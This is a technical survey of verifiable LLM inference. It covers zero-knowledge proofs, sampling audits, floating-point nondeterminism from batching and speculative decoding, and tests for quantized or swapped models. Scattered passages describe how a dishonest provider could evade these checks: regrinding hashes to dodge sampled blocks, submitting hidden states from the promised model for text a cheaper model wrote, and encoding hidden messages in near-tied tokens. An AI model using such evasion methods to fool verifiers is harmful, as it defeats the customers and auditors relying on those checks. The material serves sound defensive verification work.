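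Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a small part of the model. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. About 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for each token. FlashProve has to prove the router's choice and the work of the experts used, so the computation required depends on the number of active weights rather than the total.

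孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, follows the technical report through the process:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes.
2. It serves the customer's request in the ordinary way and sends the answer immediately, without waiting for a proof.
3. Separate hardware later runs the recorded text through an integer version of the model and keeps the trace: the matrix products, the rounding, the non-linear steps and the choice of experts.
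4. About 232 gigabytes of weights sit in the machine's ordinary memory and pass through the GPU in segments. One GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory is therefore enough, if the machine has about 290 gigabytes of its own.
5. The prover handles a batch of requests together, so that they share part of the work of checking the weights against the commitment.
6. The customer's software downloads the proof and checks it against the commitment, the input and the output, without needing a GPU.

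Each batch of proofs reveals a little of the encoded data, so a commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches, which Solberg gives as 688,127. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to spend another 39 minutes on a new commitment. Spread over that many requests, the preparation adds almost no time per request.

Batching speeds up proving, with most of the gain reached by a batch of 24. A single proof takes about 58 seconds on one H100 with 24 processor cores, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speeds as 17.41 tokens per second for one request and 111.23 for 24. A batch of 64 reaches only 123.31 and, according to the project's performance guide, is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

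In a batch of 24, each proof takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that costs about 0.8 cents, plus the cost of processor cores and memory. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on a single thread. A customer could check an occasional response on a laptop, but a service with a million requests a day would generate nearly 19 terabytes of proofs every day.

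The overhead figure people quote most, 70 to 95 times, compares proving only with prefill, the stage in which a model reads the text it has been given. The team measured prefill by running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used serving program. Per GPU, proving a batch took 72 times as long as prefill, and 94 times at the heaviest load they tested. Models write more slowly than they read, so the multiple should be lower when proving is compared with the full time needed to serve a long reply.

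The proof comes after the answer, so it cannot protect a customer who acts on the answer at once. 孙 gives the example of a customer who receives a tampered reply, and perhaps uses it, before the check fails. Verifying each answer before sending it would mean waiting minutes for a reply that now takes seconds.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in the window it runs through the model, but by default each proof checks only one output token. It checks that the token after the window is the committed model's top choice. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

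An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, using a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. 孙 reports no measurable difference in proving time and a speed of about 39 reply tokens per second. The extra coverage adds almost no computation because the model has to process the earlier tokens anyway.

FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens has to hold both the prompt and the reply, and many business requests include a document longer than that. FlashProve also does not check sampling. Solberg adds that if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes as a proof of the shorter reply.

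The limit on length may be the easiest to lift, since Sable already proves sequences of 16,384 tokens. Longer texts take more work to prove because the computation for attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of Sable's work, and proving one sequence of that length takes 1.57 times as long as proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens together.

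FlashProve's integer version of Maverick picks a different top token from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another, according to figures Solberg takes from the FlashProve report. Suppose an honest provider serves the 16-bit model, always picks the top token and writes a 100-token reply. If the differences occur independently at the lower rate, the chance that all 100 tokens match the integer model is 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1 percent. A check that required every token to match would therefore wrongly fail the provider almost every time.

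The provider can accept a looser check, which makes cheating easier for a dishonest provider, or serve the integer model itself. Solberg measured how the second option affects quality, using Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8.3 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for an ordinary 8-bit version. The score fell from 83.2 to 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 88.6 to 88.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

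These losses are modest, but a provider competing on quality would want something in return for accepting them. About a third of the loss in perplexity came from storing two of the quantities used in attention at 8 bits. Solberg estimates that storing them at 12 bits would make proofs take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384. The provider's engine would also have to reproduce the integer result exactly, which would remove some of the freedom that makes serving fast.

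FlashProve's mathematics is better verified than its software. The team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The prover has no formal proof, but that is less worrying because a faulty prover should produce proofs that fail verification.

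### How far the cost has fallen

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing zkLLM. Nine months later, proofs for a much larger model were less than a hundred times slower than ordinary inference.

| System | Model | Speed | What a proof covers | Hides the weights? |
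|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one A100 | One pass over the text, with some steps approximated | Yes |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | Every generated token | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100 | One output token by default | Yes |
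| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 | The whole reply, including sampling and where it stops | No |

Solberg compares the systems by proving time per token per active weight. By this measure, FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM, though part of the difference is due to newer hardware, since zkLLM ran on an A100, the generation before the H100. VerInf, an earlier open-source system, had also produced proofs for Maverick. 孙 reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, which took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, so its times can't be fairly compared with FlashProve's, but its proof was about 5,000 times the size.

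Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepProve* that zkLLM dealt only with particular parts of the computation, and that zkGPT, another earlier system, proved only a single token. DeepProve covers everything the model generates for a prompt, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open-weight model from Google. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute, which shortens the wait for a proof but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

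The startup Attestable claims a longer window than FlashProve. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's August launch described a limit of 16,000 tokens and integer quantization of the matrix multiplications, and that the company called both temporary. Attestable took its measurements on one H100 and labelled them alpha results. FlashProve and Sable also rely on integers, so integer quantization looks more like a limit of the current approach than a weakness of one product.

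Sable gives independent evidence of a similar overhead. Its proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model in Solberg's own serving engine. They take about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in a faster engine, which is close to FlashProve's figure even though the two systems differ in design, model and hardware. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while serving the request on the faster engine takes about a second of GPU time and costs less than a tenth of a cent. Sable's proofs are also larger, at about 135 megabytes, and they leak information about the weights, so they suit open-weight models.

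Some methods for open-weight models need less computation, but they require conditions that an ordinary API does not meet. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a method that hides as few as three known tokens among the customer's own and compares the model's output for them with stored values. This adds very little computation if the customer already uses a method that prevents the provider from telling the tokens apart. In the tests, outputs from honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the chosen scale, while a single step of further training changed the output by at least 471.

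The protocol by Gupta and colleagues adds no work at the servers beyond ordinary inference, but the customer needs two servers whose operators do not collude. A customer using Llama 2-70B this way has to store 179 megabytes locally instead of 140 gigabytes. A closed-model provider that runs its own machines is a single party with secret weights, so it would still need a TEE, a trusted auditor or a full proof.

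### Proving only a sample

The 72-fold cost applies only to the responses that somebody actually proves. If proving costs *k* times as much as serving and the provider proves a random share *q* of its responses, the added cost is *qk*. For FlashProve at one request in 10,000,

72 × 1/10,000 = 0.0072

or 0.72 percent. Even at the heaviest load, where *k* is 94, the provider would add less than 1 percent. It could prove one request in 2,500 before the cost reached 2.88 percent, the throughput that the busy server in the TEE benchmark lost. The proofs can wait, so the provider could also run them at night on GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

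Suppose a dishonest provider swaps the model in a share *s* of its responses. Any one response is both swapped and checked with probability *qs*. Over *n* responses, the chance of catching the provider at least once is

1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ

With one response in 10,000 checked, this gives:

| Responses served | 1% swapped | 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.3% |
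| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A large provider that routinely swapped models to save money would very likely be caught before long. On average, a check would catch it after about 10,000 swapped responses, whatever share of responses it swapped. Sampling therefore protects customers as a group much better than it protects any single customer. A provider that swapped 100 responses to one person would have a 99 percent chance of never being caught. A customer worried about such targeting needs more frequent checks on their own requests, or attestation of every response.

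The formula holds only if, as with re-execution, the provider commits to its records before it learns which responses will be checked. Hashing a few kilobytes of text takes almost no computation, but someone outside the provider has to choose the responses at random. A missing proof also has to count as a failure. Otherwise the provider could claim to have lost the record whenever a response without a valid proof was selected.

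The formula also assumes that a check always detects a swapped response, but FlashProve's default mode would often miss one. Two competent models frequently agree on the next token, especially within a common phrase. If the substitute model picks the same token half the time, the chance of detection per response falls to *qs*/2, and the auditor needs twice as many responses for the same confidence. The mode that checks every reply token should detect swaps much more reliably.

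Verification can also produce false alarms. If the provider serves a 16-bit model but generates proofs for an integer version, some honest responses will fail the check, so a single failure is no longer evidence of fraud. The auditor would have to compare the failure rate with the rate expected from honest service, which takes many more samples.

Song, an independent researcher not involved in Anthropic's project, proposes avoiding this by randomly checking parts of a single response. The provider serves its usual floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The proof covers only a random selection of blocks and allows a small rounding error in each. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong and the proof checks *k* random blocks, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ.

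In the version without an outside party, the provider could try to cheat this check by retrying, because a hash of its own records determines which blocks are checked. It can alter a detail and hash again until the selection misses the bad blocks. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. To catch a response in which half the computation is wrong, the proof checks 105 blocks from each of three pools. A single attempt has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of missing every bad block in a pool, so the chance that any of the 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹ or less, which is under one in a trillion.

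Catching smaller amounts of cheating takes more work. If only a tenth of the computation is wrong, each pool needs 691 blocks, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Cheating below the chosen threshold may go undetected. When an outside party supplies the randomness, the provider cannot try as many selections, and Song uses 153 blocks in total instead of 315, with a weaker guarantee of about one in a million.

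In principle, this would let a provider keep its production system and prove only a fraction of each response. But the prototype still took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof with 153 sampled blocks for a model with 0.6 billion weights, far longer than FlashProve takes to produce a proof for Maverick.

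## Batching, speculative decoding and repeatable output

Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and they often let a small model draft text for the large one. Both practices change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which alone can make the same request produce different text at different times, even though neither should change the model or the probabilities from which it draws each token. If a checker reruns a request and gets a different answer, the provider may have swapped the model, or its servers may just have been busier during one of the runs.

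### How batch size changes an answer

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from the left gives

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230 + 4 = 1230

because 1234 rounds down to 1230 both times. Adding the small numbers first gives

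1230 + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240

because 1238 rounds up. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, keeps only 8 significant bits, or a little over two decimal digits. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, but they still have to round them.

A GPU divides its additions among many processing units, and how it divides them depends on how much work it has. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with two units and rows of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the GPU splits its row so that neither unit sits idle. If the batch contains four requests, each unit gets whole rows and adds them from left to right. For a row of 1230, 4, 4 and 4, this gives:

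- One request: (1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) = 1230 + 8 = 1240
- Four requests: ((1230 + 4) + 4) + 4 = 1230

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the number of other requests in the same batch usually changed a result slightly, but their content never did.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, shows a GPU producing identical bits when it runs the same matrix multiplication a thousand times. A server would repeat its answer if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a customer cannot control what other customers send.

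To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the most likely token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

One changed token affects everything after it, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Many replies matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most barely matched again.

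### Speculative decoding

When a model writes one token at a time, the GPU spends most of each step fetching weights from memory. Checking five tokens in one pass takes little longer than writing one, and speculative decoding takes advantage of this. The standard version, which Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias described in 2022, works as follows:

1. A small draft model writes a few tokens, typically between two and eight. For each token *x*, the software keeps the probability *q*(*x*) that the draft model gave it.
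2. The large model reads all the drafted tokens in one pass, which yields its own probability *p*(*x*) at every position.
3. Starting with the first token, the software accepts each one with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). It always keeps a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)), which favours the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely.
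5. If it accepts every token, it draws one more from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

A token *x* can reach the customer in two ways. The draft model may propose it and the software accept it, with probability

*q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) = min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

Or the software may reject the proposal and draw *x* as the replacement. The total chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*), which equals Σ max(0, *p* − *q*). To turn the values in step 4 into probabilities, the software divides them by this same sum, so the sum cancels and the second route contributes max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). Adding the two routes gives

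min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*)

For example, suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and "no" 40 percent, while the draft model gives them 90 and 10. The software accepts a drafted "yes" two-thirds of the time, so it outputs "yes" in 60 percent of cases. It accepts every drafted "no", which accounts for another 10 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, it rejects a drafted "yes" and outputs "no" instead, which brings "no" to the large model's 40 percent.

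The draft model doesn't change each token's probability, but it does affect which token is chosen in a given run. To confirm that the software sampled a reply correctly, a checker therefore needs the rejected drafts, the values of *q* and the random numbers used for each acceptance and replacement. It also has to confirm that the draft model produced those values, because a provider that wanted to insert a particular token could report a very low *q* for it, and the rule would then always accept it.

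LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampling method that adds noise from a recorded seed to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed then fixes the large model's choice. If the software kept a drafted token only when it matched that choice, a checker could ignore the draft model. The provider would lose some speed, because the standard rule already accepts as many drafted tokens as any rule can while preserving the large model's probabilities.

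### What rounding does to the guarantee

The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On a GPU, a pass that checks five tokens may add numbers in a different order from a pass that writes one. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured how much this matters with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a single GPU. They always took the top token, so drafting should have had no effect on the text. They copied drafts from earlier in the text instead of using a draft model.

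Checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 90 of 150 replies, none longer than 128 tokens. Repeating ordinary one-token decoding changed none of the 60 replies compared. Padding the prompt changed 68 percent of replies, and batching four prompts changed 69 percent.

Every reply first diverged where the model's top two tokens had nearly equal scores. The gap at that point was never more than 0.375, compared with a median of 3.12 across all positions. In 39 percent of cases the two scores were exactly equal, because bfloat16 can represent scores between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding therefore mostly swaps words with similar scores. The swaps can still add up in long chains of reasoning, and Khan and Kumar R cite earlier work in which such swaps changed a model's accuracy by up to 9 percent.

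Redoing only the close token choices with one-token passes barely helped. The KV cache still held values from the wider passes, so 58 of 100 replies still differed. Rebuilding the cache as well removed all the differences, but the model then needed 7.2 passes per token instead of one.

Making every pass five tokens wide, with filler where there were no drafts, worked much better. Drafted and undrafted replies then agreed on all 100 prompts, with only 0.75 passes per token. Two-thirds of the replies still differed from those produced by ordinary one-token decoding, so a checker would have to use the same width as the provider.

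### Which methods need a fixed computation

Rounding does not interfere with attestation of the loaded code, because nobody has to repeat the arithmetic. An attested service can use any batching or speculative decoding method.

Re-execution is harder because honest runs often produce different text. In the Feynman test, the most common answer appeared 78 times in 1,000, so two honest runs would match less than 8 percent of the time. A checker can avoid most of this problem by running the model over the original reply instead of generating a new one, because a difference at one token then doesn't change the tokens that follow. The checker still needs a threshold for how large a difference to accept.

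Zero-knowledge proofs allow the least numerical error. Most current systems avoid the rounding problem by proving an integer version of the model, but that version sometimes produces a different token from the floating-point model that served the customer, as with FlashProve.

### The price of a fixed order

The direct solution is to rewrite the GPU's kernels, the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Engineers call such kernels batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of them, and with these kernels all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

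In Thinking Machines Lab's test of a whole server, making output repeatable increased the time to generate 1,000 replies from an 8-billion-weight model from 26 seconds to 42, a 38 percent loss of throughput. The lab had put little effort into optimising the code. The often-quoted figure of 20 percent applies to matrix multiplication alone. Later that month, LMSYS added a deterministic mode to the serving program SGLang and reported that jobs took 34 percent longer on average, compared with 62 percent for the lab's original kernels. It still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

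Larger models can lose much more throughput. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on three large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, and found that it cut throughput by up to 74 percent. A provider with that loss on all its traffic would need almost four times as many GPUs.

Kernels written specifically for repeatable output do far better. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a serving system in which deterministic kernels run at 95 to 99 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library and replies take about 1.8 percent longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels. One handles a whole sequence on a single processing unit. The other spreads a sequence over several units when some would otherwise be idle, but adds the numbers in the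 same order as the first.

DeepSeek calls the resulting overhead for decoding "negligible" and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual method in most major cases. It gives no throughput figures for a whole server, so outsiders can't compare it directly with vLLM's 74 percent. Still, DeepSeek has production-scale models and chose to use these kernels throughout, which it would be unlikely to do if they halved its capacity.

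### Keeping the fast kernels

Two other designs keep the fast kernels and control what they process. In Gond and colleagues' LLM-42, from January 2026, the server generates tokens as usual but holds them until they are checked. The same model then processes them again in fixed-size windows, so that the GPU always adds numbers in the same order. The server releases the tokens if the two passes agree; otherwise, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. It also replaces the KV cache entries with those from the second pass.

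LLM-42 does extra work only for requests that need repeatable output. In a test where one of 11 requests needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, against 931 with no guarantee of repeatability. SGLang's deterministic mode produced about 415, because it slows every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on an 8-billion-weight model, and their prototype doesn't yet work with speculative decoding or reuse cached text between requests.

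This advantage largely disappears in a random audit, where every response has to be repeatable. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 was then slower than even vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It also discarded from 18 percent of its tokens on an 8-billion-weight model to 45 percent on a mixture-of-experts model, where a tiny difference in the router's scores may send a token to different experts. LLM-42 makes more sense for a provider that sells repeatability as an option to a few customers.

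CoRun, designed by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch for generating output to a fixed size, such as 256 requests. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works well for large offline jobs that keep the batch full. With only one active request, however, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode.

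### When a deterministic mode still varies

A mode sold as deterministic may give repeatable output only under some conditions. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's full list of scores, bit by bit, in several serving programs. It tested whether the scores stayed the same when the batch size changed, and whether writing a text one token at a time gave the same scores as reading it in one pass. The table shows how many comparisons matched. "Triton" and "FA3" are two sets of attention kernels.

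| Serving mode | Model | Different batches | Writing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
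| Vosti | Both | All | All |

The last column matters most for re-execution, because the quick way to check a reply is to run it through the model in one pass. SGLang's deterministic mode could repeat its own answers on Llama at any batch size and still fail an exact check of this kind almost every time.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a serving program with a formal proof that batching, caching and scheduling cannot change its scores. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than ordinary serving. So far it runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. The proof covers only consistency. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would pass, so a checker still has to establish that the program runs the right model.

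### Recording the conditions

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left the serving software as it was and recorded what it did. If the batch size determines the order of addition, a checker who knows the batch size can reproduce the rounding. The provider has to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format in which it served them
- how it split the model across GPUs
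- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass

Only the last normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass. A server that mixes reading prompts and writing output in one pass also has to record the length and stage of each request.

With these conditions fixed, unmodified vLLM and another common program gave identical bits on repeated runs, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were some quantized models whose kernels let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Nobody can reproduce that order from a record of batch sizes. Switching to a different kernel solved the problem for one affected model.

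The checker does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on one attention block with a 4,000-token text, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It covers Qwen3-4B, a small model without mixture-of-experts layers, and Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware.

Emulating a GPU is slow, but an audit needs few samples. Cankaya estimates that a checker could recompute 3,200 sequences a day from a model with 100 billion active weights on about three server processors, though this excludes the slowdown from emulation, which is at least tenfold. Checking 3,200 sequences would give a 96 percent chance of catching a provider that misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

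A busy commercial service would need a longer record than Cankaya's. Khan and Kumar R's results suggest that the record should include the width of each pass in speculative decoding. If the server reuses cached text from an earlier request, the checker also needs to know how the server computed that text. On a GPU, the checker would have to replay the reply one token at a time, which is slower than checking it in a single pass.

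### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to tolerate small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's final hidden state, the internal numbers from which it calculates the next token's probabilities. The provider compresses and stores the largest of these values, which are less affected by changes in the order of addition than small ones. A checker runs the model over the prompt and reply in one pass and compares its own largest values with the stored ones. The check fails if too many values differ in their order of magnitude, or if the average or median difference in the remaining digits is too large.

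TOPLOC stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 gigabytes per billion tokens. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the reply. In tests on three open-weight models, it caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker used different GPUs. Ong and colleagues list 8-bit inference, KV cache compression, and speculative decoding and sampling among TOPLOC's limitations.

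A matching hidden state shows that the promised model processed the text, but another model may have generated it. A provider could generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the promised model over it once and submit the hidden states from that pass. The provider would keep most of the savings because processing existing text is much faster than generating it. The checker can detect this by also testing each token against the promised model's probabilities and the recorded random numbers, but speculative decoding complicates that test.

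Tolerance also lets a provider hide messages in its output. In Khan and Kumar R's data, the top two tokens were within 0.25 of each other at 8 percent of positions, or about ten positions in a 128-token reply. If a checker accepted either token at those positions, the provider could encode about ten bits per reply, and 13 replies could carry a 128-bit encryption key. Cankaya warns that a provider could modify its software to process unreported requests alongside the declared ones, then blame the differences on rounding.

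These risks matter to governments that want to verify each other's AI use, but much less to a customer who wants to know whether the answer came from the model it paid for. Cankaya found that numerical precision affected the results more than the type of GPU or the batch size did, so a check that tolerates ordinary rounding differences can still detect a quantized model.

### What remains for a large service

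For a large provider, repeatability is now mainly an engineering task. A provider that relies on attestation has no repeatability problem to fix. One that allows audits with some tolerance can keep its fast kernels and batching, but it has to store the random numbers used in sampling and either record its speculative drafts or change how it accepts them.

Exact checks need more work because the provider must write good batch-invariant kernels or keep detailed records, and the auditor must reproduce every combination of hardware and software in use. Cankaya found that just moving between two older versions of NVIDIA's libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip would need a matching checker for each.

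Large labs also have their own reasons to make output repeatable. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and small numerical differences between the serving and training software can disrupt training. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, training collapsed partway through when these differences were left uncorrected. It ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, though a statistical correction also prevented the collapse. DeepSeek built its kernels for consistent training and easier debugging. A provider that already uses such kernels for those reasons could offer exact re-execution at little extra cost.

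## Quantization, routing and the freedom to change what is served

Batching and speculative decoding leave the model unchanged except for rounding differences. Quantization changes the model's numbers, and routing can replace it with another model. A provider could still use both with verifiable serving, because it can prove that a response came from a cheap version as easily as from an expensive one. But it could no longer switch between versions without telling anyone, and providers have some good reasons for wanting that freedom.

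### What quantization saves

A model with 400 billion weights, the size of Llama 4 Maverick, takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 400 at 8 bits and 200 at 4 bits. A provider using GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory needs at least ten of them just to hold the weights at 16 bits, five at 8 bits and three at 4 bits.

The server also needs memory for the KV cache, which grows with every token of every conversation in progress. For each token, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. Suppose the model has 120 layers and each list has 1,024 numbers. One token then adds

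2 × 120 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers

to the cache, or about 0.49 megabytes at 16 bits. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 4.9 gigabytes, and storing the cache at 8 bits halves that. Sixteen GPUs have 1,280 gigabytes between them, so the number of such conversations they can hold at once is:

| Bits per weight | Memory left for the cache | Conversations, 16-bit cache | Conversations, 8-bit cache |
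|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 480 GB | 97 | 195 |
| 8 | 880 GB | 179 | 358 |
| 4 | 1,080 GB | 219 | 439 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 for both weights and cache raises the number of conversations that fit in memory from 97 to 358. Real servers hold fewer, since they need some memory for other work and may run out of computing power first. Quantization often speeds up answers too, because the GPU fetches fewer bytes for each token.

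Savings on this scale explain why quantization is so common, and many hosts disclose it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 OpenRouter endpoints that serve the open-weight models Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. Only four advertised 16-bit weights, while fifteen advertised 8-bit weights, eight advertised 4-bit weights, and ten did not state a precision.

### What outsiders can detect

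Customers of the last ten would have trouble finding out for themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained text classifiers to tell 8-bit versions of four open-weight models from the originals, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 percent of the time, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier had been right about 98 percent of the time when telling unrelated models apart, and 80 percent of the time with larger and smaller models from one family. When asked directly, the models usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave their correct size or precision less than 5 percent of the time.

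Quantization to 8 bits barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 78.2 percent on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2 percent against 29.6. The clearest loss was in the smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on a mathematics test. A provider that recognised the benchmark questions could hide even that loss by sending them to the full-precision model.

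The paper also evaluates a statistical test that compares a batch of answers from the service with a batch from a trusted copy, token by token. The test rarely detected quantization in smaller models. It did detect it in larger ones, but mixing answers from the quantized and original versions made detection harder. When 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the provider about 5 percent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

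Researchers published much stronger tests in 2026, though most of them look for a different model and treat quantization as acceptable. Mei and colleagues run each reply through a trusted copy of the claimed model. For every token, they calculate its surprise *s* (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it), the average surprise *H* that the model would expect at that point, and the variance σ² around that average. The score for the whole reply is

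*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

A provider's ordinary settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes sampling more random), shift the scores of all its replies together. The test therefore first finds the temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if this count is higher than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 permitted settings.

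With 200 requests and less than 16 cents in API charges, the test usually caught providers that swapped a tenth of their responses. Its detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged none of 26 ordinary endpoints more than 6.9 percent of the time. Two older tests, recalibrated to allow for the same honest variation, caught nothing. The new test was least effective at detecting swaps to the previous release of the same model. On long replies from one deployment of that release, its detection rate never exceeded 7 percent. The test deliberately permits 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so a provider that only quantizes should mostly pass.

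*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a chemical reagent. It keeps the questions that a model answers consistently, whether correctly or not, because other models tend to answer those differently. Across 16 models, this method detected all 155 swaps to a model that was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 tests without a swap. It flagged none of nine hosts that ran quantized versions. Comparing the answers question by question did distinguish four of the nine from the original, so quantization can leave faint traces in the answers.

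A test aimed at precision can work if it uses the right prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a model with 0.6 billion weights. If a share *ε* of responses comes from the 4-bit version and each of those gives itself away with probability *q*, the number of requests needed to catch at least one, with a chance *δ* of failure, is about

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

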